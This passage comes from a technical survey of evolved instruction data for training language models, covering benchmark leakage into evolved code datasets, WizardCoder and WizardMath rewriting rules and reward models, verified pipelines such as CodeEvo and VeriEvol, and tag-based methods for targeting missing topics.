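| Zeng and colleagues | MT-Bench | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | GSM8K | 60 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | MATH-500 | 528 | 341 | 76 | 31 |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | HumanEval | 38 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The two teams' counts differ even for the same unevolved data, so only comparisons within a team are meaningful. In mathematics, both teams found fewer matches after rewriting. The math seed questions come from the tests' own training sets and share much of the tests' wording, and each rewrite makes the wording less similar. Copied text is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores on GSM8K.

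The teams disagree about code. Zeng and colleagues found that 8-word matches between Code Alpaca and HumanEval rose from 22 to 80 after evolution, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a slight fall. The rise may overstate the contamination, because evolved instructions are longer and so contain more sequences that could match, and because many programming tasks share stock phrases about functions that take a list and return a number. Only four of the matches were 13 words long. But evolvers paraphrase, and a count of identical words will miss a paraphrased test question.

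There is stronger evidence of leakage in Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, a popular dataset of about 110,000 evolved programming tasks, also called Evol-CodeAlpaca. *WaveCoder* (2023) compares the meaning of code in the dataset and in the tests, using numerical representations from a language model, and reports serious leakage from HumanEval. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, reports overlaps with 70.7 per cent of HumanEval's questions, or about 116 of the 164. Its developers removed the overlaps before using the data. Filtering out exact matches is not enough to prevent leakage. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) criticises another model-written dataset because its developers had removed only exact copies of the descriptions or solutions in HumanEval and a similar test.

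Wang, He and colleagues estimated how much of HumanEval had leaked into training datasets. For each HumanEval problem, they found the training example that shared the largest fraction of the problem's word sequences, then averaged these fractions across the test. Most datasets averaged around 5 per cent. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct averaged 43.2 per cent, but Codefuse-Evol-Instruct, another evolved set, averaged only 8.9 per cent. The difference suggests that leakage depends more on the seed data and filtering than on evolution itself.

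They then removed the 3,120 most suspicious examples from Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, 2.8 per cent of the total, and retrained LLaMA3-8B. Its HumanEval score fell from 68.3 to 65.9, a difference of about four problems. With stricter checks on the same problems, it fell from 64.0 to 59.8. The researchers took the drop as confirmation of leakage, but the LiveCodeBench score also fell, from 15.3 to 13.0. Removing copies of HumanEval questions should not make a model worse at new contest problems, so some of the HumanEval drop may be due to ordinary variation between training runs or the loss of useful exercises.

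The evolved data's advantage over a dataset that was not evolved was almost entirely confined to HumanEval, which raises more doubt about that test. The Magicoder project also produced OSS-Instruct, in which a model writes programming tasks inspired by pieces of open-source code. A student trained on the cleaned evolved data beat one trained on OSS-Instruct by 11.6 points on HumanEval, but it led by only 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench and was 0.2 points behind on BigCodeBench, another programming test.

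Paraphrased test questions that survived the cleaning could produce this pattern, as Wang, He and colleagues suspect, but so could a similarity between the training and test tasks. *TRACER* (2026), a study of contamination in code models, describes the Code Alpaca tasks that the evolved set was built from as mostly single-function Python problems, and HumanEval consists entirely of such problems. Training on a narrow type of task is not cheating, but a test made up of the same type will overstate what the model has learned.

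Evolved programming data may still be useful. The student trained on Code Alpaca solved no LiveCodeBench problems, while students trained on the two cleaned evolved datasets solved 12.3 and 13.0 per cent. Leakage cannot explain this difference because the problems were new, but the evolved datasets also had better teachers and three to five times as many examples, which might explain it.

### Results on stronger base models

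LLaMA-13B is very weak by today's standards, and the gain from evolved data might depend on that. *Tag-Evol* includes a useful test, in which Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained three base models on seed data for general requests, mathematics and code, and on three merged rounds of Evol-Instruct made from the same seeds. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all the answers, so both sets had the same teacher. The evolved set was three times as large as the seed set.

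Training on the evolved data raised Mistral-7B's average test score from 33.9 to 40.0 and Llama3-8B's from 41.6 to 47.4. Their HumanEval scores improved most, by 13.4 and 14.1 points respectively. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the three, averaged 59.0 with both the seed data and the evolved data.

Some of the gain in the first two results may come from the extra data, which makes them harder to interpret. The third result is more striking because three times as much training data brought no improvement, even though Qwen2.5-7B still had room to improve. It scored 87 per cent on GSM8K, but failed about a third of MATH-500 and more than half of the strict version of IFEval. Evolved data raised these last two scores by less than one point.

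Wang, Zhou and colleagues think Qwen2.5 had probably already learned what the seed data could teach, so instruction tuning mainly adjusted how it responded. That fits the WizardLM results, where evolving the ShareGPT instructions doubled the HumanEval score but hardly changed the MMLU score. A base model that already writes out its reasoning and produces working functions has less to gain from examples of both.

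Chat quality improved little even on the weaker models. Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score fell from 5.4 to 5.2 with evolved data. It also fell slightly when Zeng and colleagues reran Evol-Instruct on ShareGPT in 2024.

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer base models are stronger, so using the standard Evol-Instruct prompts on seeds as simple as Code Alpaca would probably help them even less. Other ways of rewriting may do better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose a method that adds specific topics and skills to each instruction. On the same Qwen2.5-7B, with the same seeds and teacher, it raised the average from 59.0 to 61.7.

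## How are the rewriting rules changed for code and mathematics?

Developers who adapt Evol-Instruct to code and mathematics usually change the rules to match what makes problems in each field harder, which the general prompts don't do well. Many also add checks on the answers, another weakness of the general prompts.

Adding a constraint to a math problem can leave it with no answer. For example, the seed might be "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells half of them. How many are left?" and the rewrite might add "The baker packs the remaining rolls in bags of seven, with none left over. How many bags does that make?" The 24 remaining rolls can't be divided evenly into bags of seven. A teacher model may give an answer anyway, and the student model then learns from it. An extra constraint does less damage to a request for advice on food waste, because many different answers are acceptable.

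What makes a task harder also depends on the field. The equations x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x² − 5x + 5 = 0 look equally complex, but only the first has whole-number solutions that a student can find by factorising. In programming, a longer specification often only adds typing, whereas a limit on running time can require a different algorithm.

### WizardCoder's five rules

*WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shortened the general prompt to an instruction to make a programming question "a bit" more difficult, followed by one of five rules. The seed question might be "Write a function that checks whether a list contains duplicates."

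- Add constraints in about ten words, such as "Treat capital and small letters as the same."
- Replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one, for example by checking for anagrams instead of duplicates.
- Add reasoning steps if the problem needs only a few. The function might have to return the longest stretch of the list without a duplicate.
- Provide a piece of faulty code as a reference, to mislead the programmer.
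- Set stricter requirements for time or memory, but not often.

The first three come from the general prompts, and the last two are specific to code. A misleading reference for this seed could be a function that compares only neighbouring items. It works on a sorted list but misses the duplicate in [3, 1, 3], so a student that copies it fails. Luo and colleagues took the idea of using misleading references from research on attacks against code models.

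The time rule can change which algorithm the answer needs. Comparing every pair in a list of a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a program that records the items it has already seen needs about a million lookups. However, the procedure never runs the teacher's code, so a slow answer to a question about speed can still enter the training data.

GPT-3.5 rewrote the roughly 20,000 tasks in Code Alpaca and answered the new ones. Training on these new tasks and answers raised the score of StarCoder, an open 15-billion-parameter code model, from 33.6 to 57.3 per cent on HumanEval, but only from 43.6 to 51.8 per cent on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python improved from 53.7 to 71.5 per cent on HumanEval and from 56.2 to 61.2 per cent on MBPP. The gains on HumanEval may be larger partly because its problems are similar to the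 Code Alpaca tasks.

Rewriting with these rules sometimes changed the task, although none of them calls for a new one. In one published example, a Java class for storing students and their courses becomes a student database and then, in the third round, a library system.

### When to stop rewriting

Luo and colleagues also added a stopping rule. After each round, they trained a student model on the seeds and all the new tasks so far, then tested it on a separate set of problems. If the score dropped, they stopped. The best scores on both this set and HumanEval came after three rounds, when the data contained about 78,000 examples.

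This gives the student's performance some influence over the data, which the original Evol-Instruct lacks. But the rule can only accept or reject a whole round, and each decision requires training another model.

They also trained a separate StarCoder on each round alone, with 19,000 to 20,000 examples each time. The model trained on the unevolved seeds scored 45.7 per cent on HumanEval, while those trained on rounds one to four scored 56.1, 53.0, 54.3 and 51.2 per cent. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the first rewrite, and later rounds helped mainly in combination with earlier ones.

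Part of the gain from the first round came from longer examples. When Luo and colleagues trained the student models on equal amounts of text instead of equal numbers of examples, that gain shrank from 10.4 to 7.3 points. A better teacher model may explain some of the remaining gain, if the seed data kept Code Alpaca's original answers.

The choice of evolver and teacher had less effect on the larger student. The 34-billion-parameter model scored 73.8 per cent on HumanEval with GPT-4 as evolver, 73.2 with GPT-3.5, and 70.1 with a CodeLlama model of the student's own size, so most of the improvement was possible without a stronger model.

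### Making problems easier as well as harder

*WizardMath* (2023) adds rules for making problems easier. Its seeds are the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 from each. In two rounds, GPT-4 either makes a problem easier or writes a new, easier one on a different topic. In three other rounds, it makes problems harder by adding constraints, making them more specific or adding reasoning steps.

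For example, a downward round could change "How many divisors does 360 have?" to "How many divisors does 12 have?", and an upward round could change it to "How many divisors of 360 are multiples of 6 but not of 9?" A small model that fails on the original may learn the method from the easier version. The teacher is also more likely to answer an easier problem correctly.

Each round produced six new problems per seed, so five rounds with 15,000 seeds produced 450,000 new problems, or 465,000 including the seeds. The WizardMath team removed 17,000 duplicates, which left 448,000. They then removed another 30,000 to avoid overlap with the tests, using text similarity to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step answers to the remaining 418,000.

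The team trained Mistral-7B on different combinations of rounds, always including the seeds.

| Rounds added to the seeds | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 15.1 |
| First downward | 71.9 | 30.3 |
| First upward | 73.7 | 33.4 |
| Third upward | 70.2 | 30.9 |
| Both downward | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| First two upward | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| All three upward | 78.6 | 42.5 |
| All five | 81.2 | 46.2 |

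A single round of easier problems doubled the MATH score, so much of the improvement did not require harder problems. Any added round multiplied the number of problems and introduced answers written by GPT-4, whereas people had written the seed answers. Those changes may account for most of the gain from the seeds to one round.

Comparing two downward rounds with two upward rounds is fairer because both add about the same amount of new data. Upward rewriting was better by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on MATH. This is evidence that harder problems help more, but the advantage is small compared with the gain from either kind of rewriting.

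Adding the downward rounds to all three upward ones raised scores by another 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH. Easier problems seem useful alongside harder ones, but the downward rounds also added data, so a sixth round of upward rewriting might have helped as much.

### Scoring the problem and each step of the answer

After instruction tuning, *WizardMath* uses reinforcement learning, in which the student tries problems and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. Two other models determine the reward, one by scoring the problem and the other by scoring the answer.

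The instruction reward model scores a problem for difficulty and clear definition. To train it, the team ran five more rounds of rewriting and had GPT-4 rank the original and evolved versions of each seed from 1 to 6. For any two versions, the model learns to give the higher-ranked one a higher score by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_j − r_k − m)

Here r_j is the score of the problem that GPT-4 ranked higher, r_k is the score of the other problem, and m is the margin by which r_j should exceed r_k. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If r_j is 2.0, r_k is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5, then σ(1.0) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the model reverses the two scores, σ(−2.0) is about 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

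A single rating covers both difficulty and clarity, so a hard but slightly vague problem can score as well as an easy, clear one. The ranking also depends on GPT-4 detecting hidden contradictions in problems.

The process reward model scores every step of an answer for correctness. A fine-tuned Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote five answers to each problem, and GPT-4 marked each step as right or wrong to provide the training data. The score of a whole answer, r^a, is that of its worst step. The total reward multiplies this by the problem's score, r^q:

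r = r^q · r^a

One example in *WizardMath* is a question about a farm and a zoo that have 120 cows and sheep between them. A model works out the missing numbers correctly but leaves out the zoo's 20 sheep in the final sum and answers 100. The first six steps score between 0.92 and 0.97, the faulty addition scores 0.11, and the conclusion scores 0.06. The answer as a whole therefore gets 0.06. A model that scores only the complete answer gives it 0.89.

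If the instruction reward model scores this problem 0.8, the wrong answer gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, while a correct answer whose worst step scores 0.92 gets 0.736. For a vaguer problem with a score of 0.3, the rewards would be 0.018 and 0.276. The gap between good and bad answers is smaller, so a poorly defined problem has less influence on training. Multiplying the scores works only if problem scores are positive, because a negative score would give better answers lower rewards. The ranking loss does not guarantee positive scores, since it depends only on the difference between two scores.

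Both reward models improved the results. Before reinforcement learning, the main Mistral-7B student scored 82.8 on GSM8K and 48.1 on MATH. The process reward model alone raised these to 87.2 and 52.7, and adding the instruction reward model raised them to 90.7 and 55.4. Scoring only complete answers gave 84.6 and 49.6, so about three points of the process model's gain came from checking the steps. The comparison has no run with the instruction reward model alone.

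### Running the code and adjusting the difficulty

Programs are easier to check than written mathematics because a computer can run them. *CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into the rewriting process. One model, the Coder, writes a solution and test cases, and a compiler or interpreter runs them. Another model, the Reviewer, reads the task, the code and the output, decides whether the solution is correct, and explains any fault. The Coder then gets up to three attempts to fix it.

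If the solution passes, the Reviewer writes a harder task. It receives a few keywords, such as "hash table" or "recursion", and plans which concepts to combine and what steps the solution should need before it writes the task. The process can repeat up to four times for each seed.

If the Coder still fails after its corrections, the Reviewer writes a simpler version of the task, and the process ends for that seed. CodeEvo makes a task easier only when its own models can't solve it, whereas WizardMath runs a fixed number of rounds that make problems easier. CodeEvo also decides when to stop for each seed separately, which is more precise than WizardCoder's decision for a whole round.

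Sun and colleagues compared 17,000 CodeEvo examples with 25,000 produced by WizardCoder's rules, generating both sets from the same seeds with the same models. The scores below are percentages on LiveCodeBench, the collection of recent contest problems.

| Student | Models that made the data | No added training | WizardCoder's rules | CodeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Two 32-billion-parameter models | 17.1 | 14.5 | 22.3 |
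| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | gpt-oss-120B | 17.1 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Two 32-billion-parameter models | 39.1 | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-120B | 39.1 | 40.9 | 42.7 |

With the smaller generating models, data from WizardCoder's rules made both students worse, while CodeEvo's data did not. With gpt-oss-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, both methods helped and CodeEvo's lead shrank to 1.8 points. Checking probably matters more when the generating model makes more mistakes. But the 17,000 examples also came from tasks that had survived at least three rounds, and the researchers did not test the feedback loop separately from the planning or from this selection of tasks. Each score comes from a single training run.

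A task can pass the check without being worthwhile. One CodeEvo seed asks for a program that decides whether a string is the name of a past programming contest. A later version also requires the program to print "Special Case" if the contest number is a multiple of 7. The new condition is easy to verify, but it takes only one extra line of code. A wrong solution can also pass its tests, because the Coder writes the tests and the solution and can make the same mistake in both.

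### Tying the task to a real source file

A rewritten programming task can refer to functions that don't exist or combine requirements that no program can meet together. CodeAlchemy, the 2026 pipeline for pretraining data, reduces this risk by giving the evolver a real source file. A model first writes 10 to 15 requests that a developer might make about the file. The evolver then turns these into 8 to 10 harder ones, using four strategies about equally often.

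Mutation changes one request, for example by adding several constraints or a security problem. Crossover combines requests, so "Find the bug in parse_date" and "Write tests for load_orders" might become "Fix parse_date, then write tests to show that load_orders accepts the dates it used to reject." A hybrid mutates the result of a crossover, and invention produces a new request based on the code.

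Gupta and colleagues require every new request to name functions, classes or variables in the file and to add at least two new demands on reasoning, such as a dependency or a trade-off. The prompt forbids impossible requirements and external services that the code doesn't use. Its example of an impossible requirement is "O(1) sort", which would mean sorting a list of any length in a fixed time, even though the program has to read every item. WizardCoder's time rule doesn't exclude impossible requirements.

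Another filter scores each request from 0 to 9 for validity, difficulty and training value, and keeps only those with a validity of at least 8 and a high training value. Of the 265 million pairs of original and evolved requests with answers, 62 million remained, or about 23 per cent.

The filter evaluates the request but doesn't check whether the answer's code works. In another part of the project, Gupta and colleagues ran model-written solutions to short programming problems and discarded about 28 per cent of the samples. Many of the answers to the developer requests may well be wrong too. None of the project's ten experiments compares the data with and without evolved requests, so it is still unknown whether mutation and crossover improve the trained model.

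### Evolved problems in reinforcement learning

More recent work uses evolved problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the student writes its own answers and a program checks them. The program may compare a number with a known result or run code against tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) defines this training as giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty if the student moves too far from the original model.

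A problem's difficulty affects whether the student learns from it under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several answers to one problem and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer equals the average and the student learns nothing from the comparison. Rewriting an easy problem to make it harder can therefore make it useful again, but only if the student still solves it some of the time.

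A wrong reference answer also does more damage in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning. The algorithm checks many attempts against it, rewarding those that repeat the mistake and discouraging correct ones. *HardTestGen* avoids this risk by using only human-made programming problems that already have a correct program (*HARDTESTGEN*, 2025). A newly evolved problem usually has no such program.

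### Checking an answer without a reference solution

A low-effort substitute is to check whether several attempts at a problem reach the same answer. *MathSmith* (2025), which builds problems from mathematical concepts instead of rewriting seeds, rewards its problem-writing model when a majority of sampled solutions agree. This check can catch a badly defined problem that leads to a different answer each time, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the solutions share.

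*VeriEvol* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematical questions about images, using different rules for geometry, charts and other types. Two solvers answer each new question, and a third attempt breaks the tie if they disagree. A verifier then looks for evidence against the proposed answer. It may substitute a number back into the conditions of the problem, or try to eliminate the options in a multiple-choice question. Code checks the arithmetic, and image tools check that the quantities used appear in the picture.

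Another model checks whether the verifier's objections are sound, since the verifier can also be wrong. This model can keep the answer, replace it or reject the problem. Any kept or replacement answer must still pass a fixed set of checks. In the problem about rolls in bags of seven, substitution would show that any whole-number answer is wrong, because no whole number of bags holds exactly 24 rolls.

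The VeriEvol experiments measure the effects of harder questions and more reliable answers separately. With the same starting model and training method, evolved questions raised the average score over five visual mathematics tests by 1.82 points compared with unevolved ones. Adding the verifier, which makes the answers more reliable, raised it by another 2.06 points.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) reverses the usual order by starting from the solution. A model changes a working program so that the old algorithm is no longer enough, then writes a problem statement and test inputs to match. Running the new program produces the expected outputs. The problem therefore has a reference solution from the start, but the statement may not describe what the program does.

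To test this, another solver sees only the statement and writes a brute-force program, which may be slow but is easier to get right. A further model works out the outputs for the public examples from the statement alone. If the results disagree, the system tries to find and repair the fault, or discards the problem. It then measures difficulty by failure rate, without using a model judge. The target models attempt the problem several times, and the system keeps it only if they fail more often than on the seed.

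Starting from the solution, as BenchEvolver does, worked better than starting from the problem statement. With GPT-5.4-mini as the evolver, BenchEvolver produced at least one accepted problem for 45 of 65 seeds, compared with 29 when the model wrote the statement first. Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 97.7 per cent of BenchEvolver's accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3 per cent for the statement-first method.

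The evolved problems also helped the model that wrote them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained 8.7 percentage points on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning on both seeds and evolved problems, compared with about 5.1 points after training on the seeds alone. Since the same model wrote the problems and learned from them, a stronger teacher can't explain the difference. The mixture contained more problems than the seeds alone, but training on only the evolved problems also beat training on the seeds.

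Another approach is to improve the tests. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each programming problem once and then evolves only its test cases. Eight models write 64 solutions in total. A test-writing model receives a record of where some of these succeed and fail, then adds tests for missed cases and tests that separate solutions with similar results. After three rounds, the average problem had 35 tests instead of 11, and the share of solutions that passed on the first attempt had fallen from 43.8 to 31.2 per cent. The drop came from stricter checking, since the problems had not changed.

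Reinforcement learning on this dataset raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 4.2 points across four programming benchmarks. But the filter removes any test that fewer than 10 per cent of the solutions pass, on the assumption that the test is probably wrong. With 64 solutions, it removes a test that only six of them pass, even if those six are the only correct programs. This keeps faulty tests out of the training data, but it can also remove valid tests for rare cases that weaker programs miss.

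## How can rewriting be aimed at topics and skills the data lacks?

Developers can label each instruction with the topics and skills it requires, count the labels, and direct the evolver towards those that are rare or missing. Evol-Instruct does none of this, and uses its in-breadth prompt to request rarer instructions without showing the evolver the rest of the dataset.

### Measuring breadth with a map

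Xu and colleagues used a scatter plot to check whether rewriting had broadened their data. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for instructions with similar meanings. They sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters with the k-means algorithm and reduced them to two dimensions with another algorithm, t-SNE. The evolved instructions spread more widely over the plot than those from Alpaca and ShareGPT, which the researchers took as a sign of greater topic diversity.

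This is weak evidence. The researchers chose the number of clusters in advance, so k-means would have returned 20 for any dataset. t-SNE keeps similar instructions close together, but the distances between far-apart groups mean little, so a wide spread need not reflect a wide range of topics. Embeddings can also differ because of length or format rather than topic. The plot's regions are also unlabeled, so nobody can tell whether an empty area represents tax law or recipes.

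Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, put a number on the spread. They divided a similar map into a grid of 200 by 200 cells and calculated its spatial entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of instructions in cell i, and H is highest when the instructions are spread evenly. For 100 instructions in four cells, H is 1.39 (using natural logarithms) if each cell holds 25, but 0.17 if one holds 97 and the others hold one each. In samples of 20,000 instructions, Alpaca data scored 4.37, the model-written dataset Magpie scored 4.98, and the researchers' own data scored 5.02. The lead over Magpie is slight, and the measure still depends on a t-SNE map with unnamed cells.

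Comparing the wording of instructions has a different weakness. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Task Discovery* that two programming tasks can share hardly any words and still need the same algorithm. For example, counting the islands on a map and counting the groups of friends in a social network both require finding the connected parts of a graph.

### Counting what instructions ask for

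Tags can name the topics and skills that instructions cover. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the intentions in each instruction with short phrases, such as "information retrieval" or "for loop". They didn't give it a fixed list of tags, because no list would cover everything people ask a chatbot.

The first pass over a collection of public datasets produced more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants of each other. Lu and colleagues dropped every tag that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Ignoring capitals, punctuation and word endings reduced these to 7,157. Merging tags with similar meanings, such as "request for information" and "information request", left 6,587. Finally, they combined tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

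GPT-4 checked 4,000 cases, some for whether the tags were correct for the instruction and the rest for whether a tag kept the same meaning across instructions. It judged that 96.1 per cent of the first group and 86.6 per cent of the second passed. Three people checked 40 of the cases, and at least two of them accepted each one.

Lu and colleagues measure a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per instruction. Their diversity measure is close to what coverage means here. WizardLM's evolved data had more tags per instruction than the Alpaca data it came from, and it contained many of the tags found in other datasets. This overlap is better evidence of breadth than the scatter plot, although larger datasets also tend to contain more tags.

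Tag coverage can miss gaps in the data. Dropping infrequent tags removes noise, but it also removes the rare topics that a search for gaps should find. A tag counts as covered even if only one instruction has it. The full tag list includes only topics and skills already in public datasets, which may differ from what users need. More coverage does not always help either, since MT-Bench scores in the InsTag experiments levelled off between about 50 and 90 per cent coverage.

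### A seed set with one missing combination

A dataset can contain every tag and still lack some combinations of them. Suppose there are five seed instructions and four tags: "letters", "percentages", "dates" and "tables".

| Seed instruction | Tags |
|---|---|
| Write a letter announcing a 10 per cent rent increase. | letters, percentages |
| Write a letter moving our meeting to the first Friday in May. | letters, dates |
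| Write a letter summarising this table of complaints. | letters, tables |
| Which row of this table shows the largest percentage rise? | tables, percentages |
| Which invoices in this table are more than 30 days late? | tables, dates |

Every tag appears at least twice, so tag coverage is 100 per cent. But four tags form six pairs, and the seeds contain only five of them. No instruction combines percentages with dates. An example would be "A debt of £1,000 on 31 January grows by 2 per cent at the end of each following month. On what date does it first exceed £1,100?" (The answer is 30 June.)

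A system that records which pairs of tags appear in the data can request a missing pair directly. This gets much harder with a realistic list of tags. InsTag's 6,587 tags form about 21.7 million pairs, far more than the number of instructions in most datasets. Most of those pairs would make pointless tasks, so the system also needs a way to pick the useful ones.

### Adding tags to an instruction

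Tag-Evol, the method that Wang and colleagues tested against Evol-Instruct, uses tags as the rewriting rules. It works in four steps:

1. A model tags the seed data. It first names broad aspects of each instruction, such as the type of task or the skill required, and then lists specific tags under each aspect.
2. For each seed, a program draws a batch of tags from the resulting pool and sets a budget, for example three tags.
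3. The evolver chooses that many tags from the batch, leaving out any that the instruction already has.
4. The evolver plans how to combine the tags with the instruction, rewrites it, and checks the result for inconsistencies. It may add up to 20 words per tag.

The general prompts give the evolver vague directions such as "add a constraint". A tag such as "conditions on variables" is more specific, and each seed gets its own direction from a different set of tags. Specific tags also seem to improve the data. The two-stage tagging in the first step produced about 20 times as many tags as InsTag's method. On maths data for Llama3-8B, it raised the GSM8K score from 67.0 to 69.3 and the MATH-500 score from 34.6 to 38.0.

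Tag-Evol uses a tag budget instead of repeated rounds of rewriting. In Evol-Instruct, a mistake in the first round can carry over into the third, whereas Tag-Evol goes back to the original seed each time and adds more tags. Wang and colleagues used budgets of one, three and five tags for mathematics, and three, five and seven for code.

A single hard instruction therefore takes one rewrite instead of three. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues still made three rewrites per seed with both methods to keep the datasets the same size, and Tag-Evol also had to tag the seeds. Using a smaller evolver could also reduce computation. With tags from a 72-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter evolver gave a GSM8K score of 69.2, compared with 69.3 for a 72-billion-parameter one.

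Tag-Evol's average score was also higher than Evol-Instruct's on Mistral-7B (43.7 versus 40.0) and Llama3-8B (50.4 versus 47.4), as it was on Qwen2.5-7B. On all three models, the largest improvements were in following explicit constraints. For example, Llama3-8B's score on strict IFEval rose from 40.4 to 47.1, while its MBPP score stayed at 66.4.

One published example starts from "Reverse the string given in the input". After a rewrite using five tags, the program must also check that the input contains letters and numbers, convert the letters to character codes, double the numbers, and append the position of the third character. These added steps have little to do with each other, and the position of the third character is always the same. Random combinations of tags can easily produce exercises that nobody would want to do.

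Wang and colleagues also used InsTag's prompt to have GPT-4o tag 50 instructions from each round. Tag-Evol's third set contained 103 different tags, compared with 62 for Evol-Instruct and 45 for the seeds. The sample is small, and a method that inserts tags should do well on a tag count. The average number of tags per instruction rose only from 2.12 to 3.28, so GPT-4o did not tag many of the inserted details as separate intentions.

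Tag-Evol makes new combinations of tags likely but doesn't look for missing ones. In the example with four tags, suppose a program picks a seed at random and adds one of the two tags that seed lacks, also at random. The program has a 40 per cent chance of combining percentages with dates. With thousands of tags, the chance of producing any particular missing combination is tiny.

### Choosing rare seeds and testing for weaknesses

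The Infinity Instruct pipeline uses labels to decide which instructions to rewrite. Li and colleagues had Qwen1.5-72B label 9 million chat instructions, then grouped similar labels and corrected them by hand, which produced 26 broad labels and more than 15,000 narrow ones. The fuller account by Du and colleagues instead reports a pool of about 7 million instructions and 21,378 narrow labels.

Both teams chose about 1.2 million seeds by similar criteria:

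- **Rare labels.** Li and colleagues kept every instruction with a label that occurred between 20 and 200 times, and a third of those with a label that occurred between 200 and 500 times.
- **Several labels.** They gave priority to instructions that needed several abilities. Du and colleagues required more than four labels.
- **High training loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts the words of the reference answer. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Du and colleagues kept 200,000 instructions whose loss under Llama-2-7B was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average.
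- **Little improvement after training.** Du and colleagues also kept the 50,000 instructions whose loss fell least when they trained the model on a sample of the data.

The first criterion selects for coverage, and the others select mostly for difficulty. Selecting for high loss can bring in bad data as well as hard questions, because wrong or garbled answers are also hard for a model to predict.

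An evolver then rewrote the seeds with four of WizardLM's strategies and checked whether each new instruction really differed from the old one. Li and colleagues sampled evolved instructions for each type of ability, gave them to models such as Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. If a model answered badly, the instruction went into the next round of rewriting.

This targets weak areas, but unlike WizardMath, it has no step for making failed questions easier. In a more direct method from Du and colleagues, a stronger model compares the student model's answer with a reference answer, identifies the missing knowledge or skill, and writes new practice questions for it. The prompt still asks for mostly difficult questions, with only a few simple ones.

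Li and colleagues compared their student models with the official chat versions of the same base models. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding requests, and as with AlpacaEval, a model scores the answers.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0, official version | AlpacaEval 2.0, Infinity Instruct | Arena-Hard, official version | Arena-Hard, Infinity Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.1 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
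| Qwen2-7B | 20.9 | 21.9 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 20.5 | 20.5 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.9 | 33.9 | 20.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 38.1 | 46.1 | 55.7 | 66.0 |

The gains are large for Mistral and Llama but small or absent for Qwen2 and Yi. These models were also trained on 7.4 million instructions in mathematics, code and general knowledge, so the gains can't be attributed to the chat data alone. Du and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on only the 1.46 million chat instructions, and it scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard. The same base model scored 8.5 and 5.1 when trained on 143,000 Evol-Instruct examples instead.

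Size alone doesn't explain that difference, because GenQA, a dataset of 6.47 million instructions, gave only 9.1 and 3.0. But the datasets also had different teachers, which may explain much of the lead.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues controlled for dataset size by training Llama3-8B on subsets of 20,000 instructions that differed in difficulty and in how many cells of the map they filled. Scores rose with both, and seemed to depend more on the number of filled cells. This supports targeting rare topics, though the experiment didn't test labelling or the return of failed instructions separately.

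### New combinations at the right difficulty

EvoTD, Ye and colleagues' system for producing reinforcement learning tasks in programming, records which combinations already exist and prompts for new ones. The model o4-mini first extracts 56 skills, such as binary search, from olympiad programming problems, along with a list of attributes that affect difficulty, such as input size. It then writes a starting task for each skill.

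Mutation makes a task harder without changing the main skill it requires. The model chooses attributes that apply to the task and writes ten variants. In one example, a program that adds up the numbers in a sliding window gets a second window, which finds the largest of those sums.

Crossover gives the model a list of existing skill combinations and prompts it to write a task with a new one. One task produced this way combines three skills to find the smallest number of changes that will give a polygon a required area. In the example with letters, percentages, dates and tables, the prompt would list the five existing pairs, and the model could write the debt question. Mutation could then make the interest rate change every month.

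A filter decides whether each task suits the current student. It runs the program, checks that the intended skill is present, and has the student try the task ten times. It keeps the task only if the student succeeds at least once and fails at least once. If the student never writes a correct program, the model can add hints. As the student improves, the filter rejects more easy tasks and accepts harder ones.

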